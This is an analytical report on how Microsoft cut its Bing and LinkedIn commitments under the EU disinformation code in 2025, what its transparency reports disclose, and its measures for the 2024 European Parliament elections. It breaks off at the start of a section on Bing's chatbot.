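# Microsoft's commitments under the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation for Bing and LinkedIn

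## What the Code asks, and what Microsoft signed in 2022 and 2025

The Code of Practice on Disinformation is a voluntary agreement under which technology companies, advertising firms, fact-checkers and civil society groups commit to act against false and misleading information online in the European Union. Microsoft signed the current version in June 2022 for services including Bing, a search engine, and LinkedIn, a social network for professionals, both of which have very large audiences in Europe. In January 2025 Microsoft signed again for both services, but for each it kept fewer than a third of the specific measures against disinformation that it had accepted in 2022. Less than six months later the Code became part of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that requires very large online services to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, and the remaining commitments became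 subject to yearly independent audits.

Microsoft made different promises for Bing and LinkedIn from the start. Bing answers queries with links to pages that other people have published, while LinkedIn hosts its members' posts and decides which of them to show to other members. A measure about labelling posts therefore fits LinkedIn easily but fits Bing awkwardly, if at all.

### How the Code works

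Companies agreed on a first code in 2018. The European Commission reviewed how it had worked, published guidance on its shortcomings in May 2021, and left the signatories to rewrite it. Thirty-four organisations signed the new version on 16 June 2022. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Disinformation*, it has 44 commitments, divided into 128 measures. A commitment is a general promise, and its measures are specific actions under it. For example, Commitment 30 is to cooperate with fact-checkers, and Measure 30.2 is to pay them fairly.

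*The Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation 2022* (2022) defines "disinformation" broadly, to include false content that people share in good faith as well as deliberate deception, influence operations and foreign interference. The definition excludes satire, reporting errors and clearly identified partisan commentary.

After the preamble, six chapters deal with disinformation itself. Chapter II aims to keep advertising money away from disinformation, and chapter III covers political advertising. Chapter IV covers manipulation, such as fake accounts and deepfakes. Chapter V covers media literacy, warnings, and ways for users to flag falsehoods and appeal decisions. Chapters VI and VII set out platforms' commitments to researchers and fact-checkers. The last three chapters cover how the Code is run, through a public website called the Transparency Centre, a task-force that the Commission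 chairs, and rules for reporting.

Signatories don't have to accept every measure in the Code. Each fills in a subscription document stating which measures it accepts for which service, and gives reasons if it declines one as not relevant. Providers of very large services then report every six months, using a template made up of qualitative reporting elements and service level indicators. The qualitative elements are questions that a company answers in words. The indicators are figures, usually for each member state, such as the number of ads the company restricted.

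The drafters of the 2022 Code already wanted it to become a "code of conduct" under the DSA. The signatories formally requested this in October 2024 (Hermanns, 2025, *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*). The Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, endorsed the change on 13 February 2025, with effect from 1 July. Signing remains voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), full adherence may now count as an appropriate way to reduce risk under the DSA, and the yearly audit also covers the commitments a service has made.

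When the Code of Practice became a Code of Conduct in 2025, the signatories barely changed the commitments. They dropped Commitment 44, a promise by the largest platforms to pay for audits of their own compliance, which the DSA's audit made redundant. In the 2022 preamble, they agreed to review their choices and consider adding measures. The 2025 preamble, in the Transparency Centre's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, also lets them unsubscribe from measures that "cease to be relevant, pertinent and practicable", if they explain why. Microsoft was therefore entitled to withdraw from measures, though this does not establish that its explanations were good.

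### The two subscriptions compared

Microsoft's first subscription document, dated 14 June 2022, covered the whole company. Microsoft's *Code of Practice on Disinformation Baseline Report* (2023) breaks the subscription down by service in a table. In chapters II to VII, Bing has ticks for 42 measures and LinkedIn has ticks for 66. Bing has no ticks in the two advertising chapters because a separate service, Microsoft Advertising, supplies most of the ads on its pages.

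In January 2025, separate documents replaced the joint one. Bing's is dated 13 January and LinkedIn's is dated 15 January. Microsoft Advertising, which the Commission has not designated as a very large service, also signed separately on 13 January and reduced the number of measures it signed up to in these chapters from 16 to 10.

| Chapter | Bing, 2022 → 2025 | What Bing kept | LinkedIn, 2022 → 2025 | What LinkedIn kept |
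|---|---|---|---|---|
| II. Ad placements | 0 → 0 | – | 13 → 4 | 1.3, 2.1, 2.3, 2.4 |
| III. Political advertising | 0 → 0 | – | 4 → 2 | 5.1, 7.3 |
| IV. Integrity of services | 6 → 1 | 16.1 | 7 → 4 | 15.1, 15.2, 16.1, 16.2 |
| V. Users | 16 → 7 | 18.2, 19.1, 19.2, 20.2, 22.2, 22.3, 22.7 | 20 → 7 | 18.2, 19.1, 19.2, 20.2, 23.1, 23.2, 24.1 |
| VI. Researchers | 11 → 4 | 26.1, 26.3, 28.2, 28.3 | 11 → 3 | 28.1, 28.2, 28.3 |
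| VII. Fact-checkers | 9 → 0 | none | 11 → 0 | none |
| **Total** | **42 → 12** | | **66 → 20** | |

Microsoft dropped 30 measures for Bing and 46 for LinkedIn, about 70 per cent in each case, and added none for either. The most detailed reply to the withdrawals, Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*, puts the cuts lower, at 56 per cent for Bing (75 to 33) and 53 per cent for LinkedIn (99 to 47). The figures differ mostly because Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin organisation that joined the Code in 2023, also counted the chapters on running the Code, where both services retained most of their promises. Its 2025 totals are slightly off, as the forms give 34 for Bing and 44 for LinkedIn. Even by its count, Microsoft's three services made the deepest cuts of any, against an average of 31 per cent across the platforms.

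For both Bing and LinkedIn, Microsoft dropped all its commitments on fact-checking and media literacy, as well as the whole of Commitment 14, under which signatories agree on a common list of manipulative tactics and act against them. It also declined to work on structural indicators, which are meant to measure how common disinformation is on each platform. Microsoft kept only seven measures for both services. Under these, it still promises to share information about influence operations, have policies against harmful falsehoods, explain how it ranks content, support common standards for tracing where content comes from, tell researchers what data they can get, and not obstruct them.

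Their other commitments differ. Bing still offers researchers access to some data, which LinkedIn no longer promises under the Code. LinkedIn still promises that users can flag falsehoods and appeal against its decisions, and it kept the commitment on AI-generated content that Bing dropped. LinkedIn bans political advertising, and it kept two measures that require it to state the ban in its policies and let people report ads that break it. Democracy Reporting International is therefore wrong that Microsoft left the political advertising chapter altogether.

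Ticking a measure can also commit Microsoft to less than it appears to. In 2022 LinkedIn subscribed to Measure 1.4, on buying advertising, but in its report on that subscription Microsoft calls the measure "not relevant" because LinkedIn buys no advertising for others. In 2025 Bing accepted Measure 16.1, on sharing information about influence operations, but specified that it would mostly receive such information.

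### Bing's reasons

Microsoft begins Bing's form by arguing that people come to a search engine with a question, and that some have good reasons to look up false material. It says that Bing does not host users' posts or let users share them with one another. It also argues that removing lawful pages from the results would restrict access to information, so Bing prefers to rank trustworthy sources first. Microsoft's most common objection, which follows from this argument, is that a measure suits social media and not search. It makes this objection in some form for 19 of the 30 dropped measures.

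This reasoning is convincing for some measures. Fake accounts and bought engagement, both listed in Commitment 14, mainly matter where there are posts to amplify, although malicious deepfakes and hacked documents, also listed there, can appear in search results too. But Bing was also a search engine in 2022, when Microsoft applied the same test and accepted the measures it has now dropped. It declined Measure 18.1 at the time on the grounds that search engines do not make content go viral, and Measure 31.1 on the grounds that Bing does not showcase users' content. Microsoft marks these refusals "Unchanged" in the 2025 form.

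The argument is weakest on fact-checking. Microsoft writes that Commitment 30 is not relevant to Bing because user content "is the focus of this Commitment", but nothing in the commitment depends on users posting anything. Under it, signatories make agreements with fact-checkers to cover every member state, pay them fairly, help them work across borders, and consult the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of researchers, fact-checkers and media literacy experts. By contrast, the drafters explicitly limited two other fact-checking measures, 31.1 and 32.2, to services with user content, and Bing had declined both in 2022.

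Commitment 15 applies to companies that operate AI systems and "disseminate" AI-generated or manipulated content. Microsoft says that Bing does not disseminate content and so cannot subscribe to the commitment "as drafted", though it offers to help update the wording. This would be a fair reading if Bing only linked to other people's pages, but it is harder to defend for text that a search engine's own AI writes and shows to the user. Microsoft itself mentions the "evolution of AI in web search" as a reason to revise the wording.

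Microsoft has its best reason for leaving Commitment 27, which was to develop and fund an independent body to vet researchers who want access to data. Microsoft says this commitment overlaps and may conflict with Article 40 of the DSA, which now provides a legal route for vetted researchers. Every other platform also left the commitment. Democracy Reporting International still regrets the loss, because EDMO had already made progress towards setting up such a body.

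Microsoft says little about auditing in Bing's form. It declines Measure 28.4, on funding research, because it finds the processes and standards too unclear to be auditable. It makes a similar point about four measures on the Transparency Centre, which it says do not depend on Bing alone. It also calls Measure 28.1, on having staff to help researchers and keeping in touch with them, "vague and ambiguous". LinkedIn accepted that measure, although it complains about vague wording at far greater length.

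### LinkedIn's reasons

In its form, LinkedIn (2025) argues mainly that its platform carries little risk. It says that members use their real names and that colleagues and employers can see what they post, so most keep to professional subjects. It adds that its first two systemic risk assessments, which the DSA requires every year, rated the remaining risks most relevant to disinformation as "Low". LinkedIn concludes that many of the Code's measures would be disproportionate. It uses this argument for 41 of the 46 measures it dropped, sometimes as a fallback. Its reasons for dropping the other five are easier to accept. Three cover business that LinkedIn says it does not do, and two concern a common definition of political advertising, which a 2024 EU regulation now supplies.

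Unlike Bing's main argument, LinkedIn's argument from its "Low" risk rating rests on evidence that did not exist in June 2022. Democracy Reporting International found that LinkedIn's 2024 risk assessment rated election misinformation as "likely" to occur and "critical" in severity, which made the overall risk "high". The two ratings need not contradict each other, because "Low" describes the residual risk after LinkedIn's safeguards and "high" appears to describe the risk before them. But the safeguards listed in the assessment include "external fact-checkers" and a collection of fact-checking resources in several languages. If fact-checking helps reduce the risk, the low rating is a poor reason for giving up commitments on fact-checking.

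LinkedIn argues that the measures are unnecessary "in addition to those currently in effect", and it does not announce that it will stop using fact-checkers. The withdrawal may therefore change little in its daily practice, but the Code no longer obliges LinkedIn to cooperate with fact-checkers, report on that work or have an auditor check it.

Democracy Reporting International also cites a case from July 2024, when a LinkedIn post falsely described the suspect in the fatal stabbings at a children's dance class in England as an illegal immigrant. The claim went viral on other platforms, and riots followed in England and Northern Ireland. The case shows that real names and a professional audience do not always prevent false claims, although one post does not refute a risk assessment and the worst of the spread took place elsewhere.

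For 16 of the dropped measures, LinkedIn first argues that it removes disinformation instead of labelling it, and that measures built around labels do not apply because removal goes further. This argument holds for some of the 16, such as the measures on showing users fact-checks and warnings. It does not hold for Commitment 31, under which platforms "integrate, showcase, or otherwise consistently use" the work of fact-checkers. Measure 31.2 lists labels, information panels and "policy enforcement" as examples of such use. A platform that removes posts after consulting a fact-check is therefore doing what the measure describes.

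Fact-checkers would dispute that removal is the better remedy in the first place. EFCSN's *Statement on Platforms’ Reduced Commitments to the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) came out on 22 January 2025, the day the Commission published the new forms. EFCSN, the European Fact-Checking Standards Network, has more than 50 member organisations. It argues that a label gives readers context and leaves speech alone, and it cites research, including a 2023 study from MIT, which suggests that labels reduce both belief in false content and the sharing of it. That is evidence that labels work. It is not a comparison with removal, and a falsehood that LinkedIn has taken down reaches nobody on LinkedIn. The comparison matters most for the falsehoods LinkedIn does not catch or is not sure enough about to delete, and there a policy of removal alone leaves readers with nothing. (EFCSN also has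 a stake in the outcome, since many fact-checkers depend on money from platforms.)

LinkedIn's remaining complaint, which it attaches to only eight measures, is about the audits. The eight include measures on media literacy and on cooperation within the advertising industry, but none on fact-checking. LinkedIn argues that phrases such as "media literacy", "critical thinking" and "best practices" are too vague to audit, and that audits would take away the flexibility that the Code gives to platforms with different risks. It gives an example from the DSA, which requires some actions "without undue delay". Whether a delay is undue depends on the circumstances, and a natural disaster might excuse a long one. But an auditor needs a fixed limit to test against, so LinkedIn had to set one time limit for all cases.

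LinkedIn's auditor also counts immaterial lapses, which creates "a perfection standard". A trivial failure leads to a negative finding and then to a recommendation, which management has to deal with whether or not it concerns a real risk.

Democracy Reporting International calls the argument from legal risk weak, because the Code is more specific than the DSA. Each commitment has its own questions and indicators, and one indicator for media literacy is the number of times people saw the material. This answers only half of the complaint, because the indicators define what LinkedIn has to count but not how much is enough. The revised preamble helps more, because it has companies give auditors the benchmarks they use to check their own compliance, and the signatories expect these to differ between services. LinkedIn could have proposed a modest benchmark for media literacy that suited a low-risk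 platform.

LinkedIn's decision to keep Commitment 24 also undercuts the example. That commitment requires platforms that have wrongly acted against a user's post or account to reverse the decision "without undue delay". LinkedIn had already set a time limit for the DSA, so it evidently found the phrase acceptable.

The point about perfection is harder to dismiss, because every extra measure a company signs is another chance to fail, while declining one takes a paragraph of explanation. That gives any company a reason to sign less, whatever its risks. Democracy Reporting International itself notes that after a negative finding, a platform has one month to address the auditor's recommendations. But on its reading of the DSA, a platform that declines a measure must show that its alternative works at least as well, and a refusal without a valid explanation may count as a breach.

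### Who noticed that Bing left too

Of Microsoft's two services, LinkedIn drew almost all the public criticism. EFCSN condemns the "complete withdrawal" of Google, YouTube and LinkedIn from the fact-checking chapter but does not mention Bing, which had dropped all nine of its measures there. Agence Europe's news report on the forms, *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments under European Code of Practice*, also names those three services but not Bing.

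Democracy Reporting International did notice, but it mistakenly writes that Bing offered "the same justifications as LinkedIn". LinkedIn cited its risk rating and its practice of removing falsehoods, while Bing cited the nature of search. So none of these replies addresses Microsoft's actual argument for Bing, although the text of Commitment 30 answers it.

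## What the transparency reports disclose

Until March 2025, Microsoft reported on all its services in one document. Microsoft and LinkedIn published their first separate reports, on Bing and LinkedIn respectively, in September 2025. Both are titled *EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) and cover January to June of that year. Reports on the second half of 2025 were published at the Transparency Centre in March 2026, the first since the Code came under the DSA. Microsoft Advertising reports only once a year because the six-monthly schedule applies to very large services. Its separate report, also at the Transparency Centre, covers the ads on Bing's pages for the whole of 2025.

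### From a policy to a published number

All the reports follow the same template. For each commitment, a company first answers two yes-or-no questions: whether it has introduced anything new in the past six months, and whether it plans to in the next six. For each measure, it then answers the qualitative reporting elements in words and fills in the service level indicators. An indicator usually has a table with a row for each of the 27 EU member states and for Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, the other members of the European Economic Area (EEA). In a note above the table, the company explains how it counted.

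Indicator 2.1.1, for example, covers LinkedIn's promise under Commitment 2 to keep disinformation out of ads. In its written answer, LinkedIn quotes its rules, which forbid false or misleading content and require factual support for any claim in an ad. Automated systems check each campaign when an advertiser submits it, and reject it or pass it to human reviewers if it may break the rules. Members can also report a running ad as "Misinformation". LinkedIn counts the ads it restricted under its misinformation policies by the country each one mainly targeted. For January to June 2025, it counted one ad for France, one for Spain, and none for any other country. It stopped both ads before anyone had seen them. For July to December, LinkedIn reported in the Transparency Centre that the count was zero in every country.

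LinkedIn suggests that the figures are low because most of its advertisers are businesses selling to other businesses, and because its ads may cost more than ads elsewhere. This is plausible, but the count could also be as low as two because reviewers missed most false ads or rejected them under a different rule. LinkedIn separately bans fraudulent and deceptive ads, and it does not make clear whether the count includes ads rejected as fraudulent. It also does not say how many ads it checked in total.

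The yes-or-no answers about new and planned measures do not always show whether anything changed. In September 2025, LinkedIn answered under Commitment 2 that it planned further measures, namely "to continue to assess its policies and services". Six months later it reported nothing new and repeated the plan word for word. Elsewhere it answered "No" when something had changed. In the March 2026 report, LinkedIn explains that advertisers targeting the EU must declare whether their ad is political, and that it rejects ads declared political. It had not mentioned this declaration in September, yet it reports no new measures under the same commitment.

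Bing's answers in the reports also contain old text. Microsoft's *Report March 2026* (2026), the web version of Bing's report, mentions information from partners in German, Polish, Romanian and Portuguese for "countries that had elections in the period", but the election chapters for that period cover the Netherlands, Czechia and Ireland. The PDF of the same report does not contain the quoted phrase.

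### LinkedIn's removals

LinkedIn removes specific factual claims that are "demonstrably false or substantially misleading and likely to cause harm". A false claim that is unlikely to cause harm can therefore stay up, and LinkedIn gives the author the benefit of the doubt when a violation is not conclusive. Its rules also cover content meant to interfere with an election, undisclosed deepfakes, and health claims that directly contradict the leading health authorities.

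Members can report a post in four or five clicks, and automated systems flag others for LinkedIn's moderators. LinkedIn had about 1,460 moderators worldwide and 140 in the EU at the end of 2025. When LinkedIn removes a post, it usually emails the author a link to a notice with the reason and a way to appeal. To appeal, the author has to confirm that they have read the policy and still believe the post complies. If the appeal succeeds, LinkedIn puts the post back.

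| LinkedIn, content removed as misinformation | Jan–Jun 2025 | Jul–Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 3,686 | 634 |
| Netherlands | 2,586 | 684 |
| Germany | 1,646 | 300 |
| Denmark | 344 | 247 |
| **All EEA countries** | **12,675** | **3,254** |
| Removals appealed (EEA) | 79 | 228 |
| Appeals granted (EEA) | 13 | 110 |
| Median time to decide an appeal | 1 hour | 12 hours |

Removals fell by 74 per cent from one half-year to the next, and LinkedIn does not explain why. They had been steady before that. LinkedIn also publishes a count under the DSA, of content it removed as misinformation on its own initiative, and this stood at 12,100 for the second half of 2024 and 11,956 for the first half of 2025. (The DSA figure differs from the 12,675 in the table for the same months, presumably because LinkedIn defines it differently.)

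Removals may have dropped because members posted less misinformation, because LinkedIn caught less of it, or because LinkedIn started to record some of it under another heading. Some evidence supports the last explanation. LinkedIn does not notify authors when it removes deceptive commercial content posted in high volume, and people who receive no notice are unlikely to appeal. Moving such content out of the misinformation category would therefore have reduced removals and raised the share appealed, which did rise from 0.6 to 7 per cent. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the number of appeals also almost tripled.

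More worryingly, LinkedIn granted 16 per cent of those appeals in the first half of 2025 and 48 per cent in the second. In its March 2026 text, it also dropped a sentence saying that human review "plays a significant role" in moderation, though it still writes that trained reviewers generally look at reported content. These facts could reflect more automation and more mistakes, or a more generous appeals team, but one deleted sentence is weak evidence for either. LinkedIn also does not explain why Denmark accounted for 54 of the 228 appeals but only 8 per cent of the removals.

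LinkedIn's March 2026 report gives two different explanations of how it assigns removals to countries. The same table, identical in every row, appears under indicators 18.2.1 and 24.1.1. Under one, LinkedIn says it located authors by their IP address, and under the other, by the location in their profile. The two methods would almost certainly have given different results for at least one of the thirty countries, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong.

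Even a perfectly consistent count of removals would leave out the falsehoods LinkedIn missed and how many people read a post before LinkedIn removed it. Under indicator 18.2.1 of the template, LinkedIn is supposed to report "meaningful metrics" of impact, such as the effect on a post's visibility, but it fills those columns with data on appeals. It reports views for the two ads it restricted during the year, but not for the nearly 16,000 pieces of content it removed. It also does not track removals by subject, so nobody can tell how many concerned vaccines, an election or the war in Ukraine. Estimating what LinkedIn misses requires outside sampling, which Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) attempts for LinkedIn but not for Bing.

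LinkedIn also reports how many members changed the order of their feed, which they can sort by relevance or by date. In the EEA, 113,608 members used this setting in the first half of 2025 and 79,779 in the second. LinkedIn does not say which order they chose.

LinkedIn puts a "Cr" icon on images and videos that carry Content Credentials, a technical record of where a file came from and whether someone made or edited it with AI. Members can click the icon to see that history. Files without the record get no icon. LinkedIn does not report how many files have the icon, or any other figures on AI-generated content. The only new step it lists under the AI commitment, in both halves of 2025, is more openness about its use of personal data for generative AI, which is a privacy matter and has little to do with disinformation.

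### How Bing ranks pages, and what it counts

Bing's report for the second half of 2025, also in the Transparency Centre, contains much more explanation than data. Microsoft does remove some results for legal or policy reasons, but Bing's main defence is to rank better sources higher. It scores sites for "quality and credibility", and part of that score is the page's authority. Bing judges authority by:

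- reputation, meaning which other sites link to the site, so that a well-known news site beats a new blog;
- the level of discourse, which is low if the page promotes violence or resorts to name-calling;
- the level of distortion, or how well the site separates fact from opinion and whether it labels satire;
- origin, meaning whether the site reports at first hand or credits its sources, and whether it is open about who owns it.

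These criteria are sensible guides to which sources to trust, and they don't simply favour big publishers. Microsoft notes that a first-hand account on a personal blog could outrank unsourced material. But the criteria assess sources and pages rather than individual claims, so a false claim on a polite site with many inbound links could score well on all of them.

Bing takes in fact-checks that publishers have tagged with ClaimReview, an open format for fact-checks, and can show fact-check articles in a row of news stories at the top of the page. It also displays "Answers", which point users to authoritative sources. To rank sites, Bing uses trustworthiness ratings from fact-checkers and research organisations, among other signals. Microsoft also tries to stop Bing from suggesting searches that lead to poor sources, and users can turn suggestions off.

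Bing's spam rules forbid the usual methods of manipulating search rankings, such as stuffing a page with keywords, building artificial networks of links, or cloaking, which means showing the search engine something different from what visitors see. Bing can demote an offending site or remove it from the index. Microsoft gives no figures for these actions because it cannot distinguish spam that spreads disinformation from spam used for phishing or other purposes.

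For some complex questions, Bing puts an AI summary above the ordinary links, labelled as AI-generated and with a list of sources. Copilot Search, a separate mode, builds a whole page of results this way. Both rely on the same ranking, so weaknesses in it carry over into the AI's text. If Copilot Search detects that a request or a draft answer may be misleading, it can withhold the answer, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search. The terms for Bing's image and video creation tools prohibit disinformation, and Microsoft filters both prompts and outputs. Microsoft has withdrawn from the commitment on AI and describes these measures under the commitments on safe design and the origin of content. It does not report how often Copilot Search withholds an answer or how often its answers are wrong.

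In the chapters on the integrity of services and on users, Microsoft has four indicators to complete for Bing and gives figures for one. It leaves indicator 18.2.1 empty, saying that Bing has no user posts and that nothing goes viral there. This reason is weak, because Measure 18.2 expressly mentions downranking and action against webpages that persistently break the rules, and Bing does both. A better reason would have been that it is difficult to sort one kind of spam from another.

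The indicator that Bing does complete, 22.7.1, concerns Russia's war against Ukraine. For certain searches about the war, Microsoft raises authoritative sources and lowers others, which it calls a "defensive search intervention". It reports the number of these queries and their "impressions", presumably the number of times people saw the results. In the second half of 2025, Germany had 8,298 such queries and 312,600 impressions, France had 4,747 and 178,814, and Poland had 2,753 and 23,942. The EEA totals were 43,511 and 784,614.

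Microsoft says it applies these interventions worldwide and translates the queries automatically, yet 14 of the 27 member states show three queries or fewer. Among them are Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which border Russia, and Hungary, Slovakia and Romania, which border Ukraine. Population does not explain the differences, because Ireland has 3,583 queries and Romania, with several times as many people, has one. Either the interventions hardly work in some languages or the data are incomplete. Microsoft does not address the low counts in its note on the table.

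The table also contains errors. The printed EU total for queries is 30,277, but the rows add up to 41,142, and the EU total for impressions repeats the EEA figure. Microsoft says it revised its descriptions of the two columns "for accuracy", which makes comparisons with earlier reports risky. The figures show how often Bing intervened, but they don't measure whether users ended up with better information.

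Microsoft's *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* lists 31 orders from member state authorities between January and June 2026. This figure is more recent than the others for Bing, but it counts government orders and does not cover Bing's ranking decisions.

### What went missing after January 2025

In its baseline report of January 2023, Microsoft gave data for only one month, either December 2022 or mid-December to mid-January. Multiplying those figures by six would be an unreliable way to compare them with a later half-year, because the month includes the Christmas holidays, when activity on a professional network may not be typical. The baseline is more useful as a record of which subjects Microsoft reported on at the time.

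Microsoft's report for January to June 2023 devoted 27 pages to Commitment 14, on manipulative tactics, up from 18 in the report half a year earlier. The sections on the main media literacy commitment and on fact-checking stayed at about 11 and 12 pages. All these pages covered Bing and LinkedIn, because Microsoft Advertising had not signed any commitments in those chapters. The March 2026 reports replace them with only the words "not subscribed" for both services.

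Page counts are a crude measure, and much of the old text described policies that still exist. The loss of figures on fake accounts is more definite. LinkedIn still bans fake accounts and describes how it looks for them, using AI that detects groups of them and limits on activities that abusers favour. But its report no longer includes a table of the results. In the March 2026 chapters on Ukraine and on Israel and Hamas, LinkedIn refers readers to indicators 12.1.1 and 14.2.1 for data on manipulative behaviour, but neither is in the report. Indicator 14.2.1 was dropped when LinkedIn left Commitment 14, and 12.1.1 belongs to a commitment on political advertising that LinkedIn did not accept in 2022 or 2025.

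Microsoft still reports some of the work it stopped promising, but under other commitments. Bing left the media literacy commitment, yet under Commitment 22, on tools for judging information, Microsoft reports a toolkit on AI for newsrooms that it developed with the Poynter Institute, an American journalism organisation. People downloaded it 1,857 times in three months, and 431 attended the online launch. Microsoft does not break these numbers down by member state, so it is hard to tell from them how much Europeans benefited.

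Bing and LinkedIn differ in the data access they offer researchers. In 2023 Microsoft wrote that Bing had already given search data to researchers and was looking for partnerships to make access regular. Bing has kept the measures on public access to anonymous data and on repairing the access systems when they fail. LinkedIn dropped both, but still describes what it offers under another measure. The datasets it has published so far cover jobs, skills and gender equity at work, and are of little use for studying disinformation. Researchers who want data on public posts must apply to use LinkedIn's programming interfaces. LinkedIn says it is expanding this access for research on disinformation, but does not report how many researchers have applied or been accepted.

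The reports also still cover fact-checking. In 2023 Microsoft named two new partners, the Spanish fact-checkers EFE Verifica and the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders. In its 2026 answer on source ratings for Bing, it refers only to "trusted fact checkers and research organizations". LinkedIn writes that its moderators work with external fact-checkers "as needed", but does not say who they are, which languages they cover or how often moderators work with them.

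## Measures for the 2024 European Parliament elections

EU citizens elected a new European Parliament from 6 to 9 June 2024. It was the first European election since Microsoft signed the strengthened Code and added a chatbot to Bing. At the time, all of Microsoft's 2022 commitments for Bing and LinkedIn still applied.

The Code contains few duties that apply only to elections. Microsoft's *Report March 2025* (2025) quotes Commitment 37, under which signatories take part in the task-force. Under Commitment 42, they give the Commission information about an election if it asks, including special chapters in their regular reports, in line with a rapid response system that the task-force sets up. Microsoft included a chapter on its preparations in its March 2024 report. It reported again in September 2024, along with Google, Meta and TikTok. The European Commission's *Online platforms report on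 measures to protect European election integrity* (2024) describes this round of reports as focused on the June vote.

Some of Microsoft's other election work fell under general commitments that apply year-round. Voting information on Bing fits Measure 22.7, on leading users to authoritative sources, and a public campaign about deepfakes fits the commitment on media literacy. But the Code did not require LinkedIn to ban political ads, or Microsoft to offer security services to political parties, open a page for reporting deepfakes, or join the 2024 Tech Accord on deceptive AI.

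### Bing and LinkedIn before the vote

For Bing, Microsoft listed fifteen measures in March 2024, but many applied its ordinary ranking policy to the election. The measures specific to the election included panels showing when and how to vote, and links to the European Parliament's election site. Microsoft also tested Bing's AI features by trying to make them fail on political questions, and hired outside experts to help assess the risk of misinformation from its image generator.

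Bing was completing an additional agreement with fact-checkers to cover EU member states and languages and include local coverage of the elections. It used Reporters Without Borders data on trustworthy news sources for countries including Bulgaria, France, Greece, Germany, Latvia, Poland and Romania. According to Microsoft's *Addressing the deepfake challenge ahead of the European elections* (2024), two weeks before the vote Bing had banners about the election and results that linked to the Parliament's information in all 24 official EU languages.

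In March, Microsoft had no figures on the effect of these measures, but hoped to report later how often people saw the panels. It later compiled a dataset of election-related searches in several EU languages, which researchers can apply to use.

LinkedIn relied mostly on rules and staff it already had. It bans political ads, including ads that exploit a sensitive political issue, and it named the European elections as such an issue. About 235 of its content reviewers worked in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Its news editors were to select and adapt election stories for each country, and outside fact-checkers assessed some members' posts. LinkedIn was also trying to extend its fact-checking to more languages.

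In its March 2024 report, Microsoft writes that LinkedIn staff manually review and approve ads related to the "European Commission elections", presumably meaning the Parliament elections. Given LinkedIn's ban on ads about the elections, it is not clear which ones staff would approve. They may include official reminders to vote.

LinkedIn did not separately count the election posts it removed or sent to fact-checkers, so its figures cannot show whether the extra preparation made a difference.

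### The company-wide programme

Microsoft's Democracy Forward team, which was formed in 2016 and first dealt with cyber threats, worked on elections across the company. Much of its work in 2024 was meant to fulfil the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections, a voluntary agreement technology companies announced at the Munich Security Conference in February. Twenty companies signed at first, and 27 had signed by May, with Microsoft and LinkedIn as separate signatories. The accord covers fake or altered video, audio and images of candidates and election officials, as well as material that gives voters false information about when, where or how to vote.

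Microsoft offered several services to the people running campaigns and elections:

- AccountGuard gives extra protection against hacking to campaigns, journalists, think tanks and non-profit organisations. It was available in 23 member states and at the European Parliament.
- The Election Communications Hub put governments and election authorities in touch with Microsoft's security and support staff if they had a security problem.
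- A web page, open since February 2024, let candidates report deepfakes of themselves on Microsoft's consumer services.
- Content Integrity tools let parties and news organisations attach Content Credentials to their own images and videos. Microsoft had first planned a trial for American campaigns, and extended the tools to all EU campaigns before the vote.

AccountGuard and the hub are useful against hackers but have little to do with what people see on Bing or LinkedIn. Content Credentials are more relevant. On 15 May, three weeks before voting started, LinkedIn began to label files that carry them. They help a party prove that a video is its own, but they are much less useful for catching fakes, because someone who makes a deceptive video can leave the record out.

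Microsoft launched a voter campaign called "Check. Recheck. Vote." in all 27 member states about two weeks before the election. It warned about deepfakes and directed people to official voting information. Microsoft later reported that the campaign had reached "hundreds of millions of people" and that millions had interacted with it, but these figures are global and include Britain and the United States.

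In 2024 Microsoft held nearly 200 training sessions on deceptive AI for political stakeholders in 25 countries, with more than 4,300 participants. Almost 50 of the sessions, about a quarter, took place in the European Economic Area, but they had only about 500 participants, roughly an eighth of the total. Some of these sessions prepared for the French parliamentary elections. Five hundred participants is a modest number for a vote in 27 countries, although a trained campaign official may pass the advice on to many colleagues.

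### The Rapid Response System

The Rapid Response System was a temporary channel between the platforms and the other organisations that had signed the Code. Fact-checkers and civil society groups used it to notify a platform of posts, accounts or trends that seemed to threaten the election and needed quick attention. The platform checked the material against its own policies, decided what to do, and told the sender its decision in writing or in conversation. The sender could discuss the decision but could not overrule it.

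EDMO, which helped to create and monitor the system, counted 18 notifications before the vote. Seven went to Meta, six to YouTube and five to TikTok, so none went to Bing or LinkedIn. The platforms responded to all 18. In 12 cases they removed or banned at least some of the content or accounts, in two they added a label, and in one they combined a label with other measures. In the other three they found no breach of their rules. X, which was not a signatory of the Code at the time, responded to two of the four notifications EDMO sent it through a separate channel.

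EDMO concluded that the system had generally worked well, but noted that no major incident had occurred in the last days before the vote, so it was unclear how the system would handle one. EDMO also thought the platforms removed too much content, because unexplained removals can feed accusations of censorship. LinkedIn, by contrast, prefers removal to labels, as its later subscription form shows.

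The lack of notifications about Bing and LinkedIn is weak evidence that they were free of election disinformation. Eighteen notifications is a small number for the whole EU, and the groups that sent them had limited staff. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, assigned one full-time employee to watch the platforms. Democracy Reporting International sent four notifications between May and July, two of them after the vote, and all four concerned TikTok accounts with unclear links to politicians or parties.

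Democracy Reporting International had also found a serious problem with Microsoft's chatbot, but it took its findings to the companies, to working groups under the Code and to the Commission instead of using the reporting system. That system was designed for posts, accounts and trends that a platform could assess one by one, so it was not well suited to a chatbot that gives different wrong answers to different voters.

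Bing and LinkedIn both set up a special process to handle notifications during the French and Romanian elections later in 2024. Bing was still part of the system in the second half of 2025, when it again received no notifications.

### Bing's chatbot and the voters

Microsoft added Bing Chat, later renamed Copilot, to its search engine in February 2023. The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write answers from pages that Bing had found and ranked.

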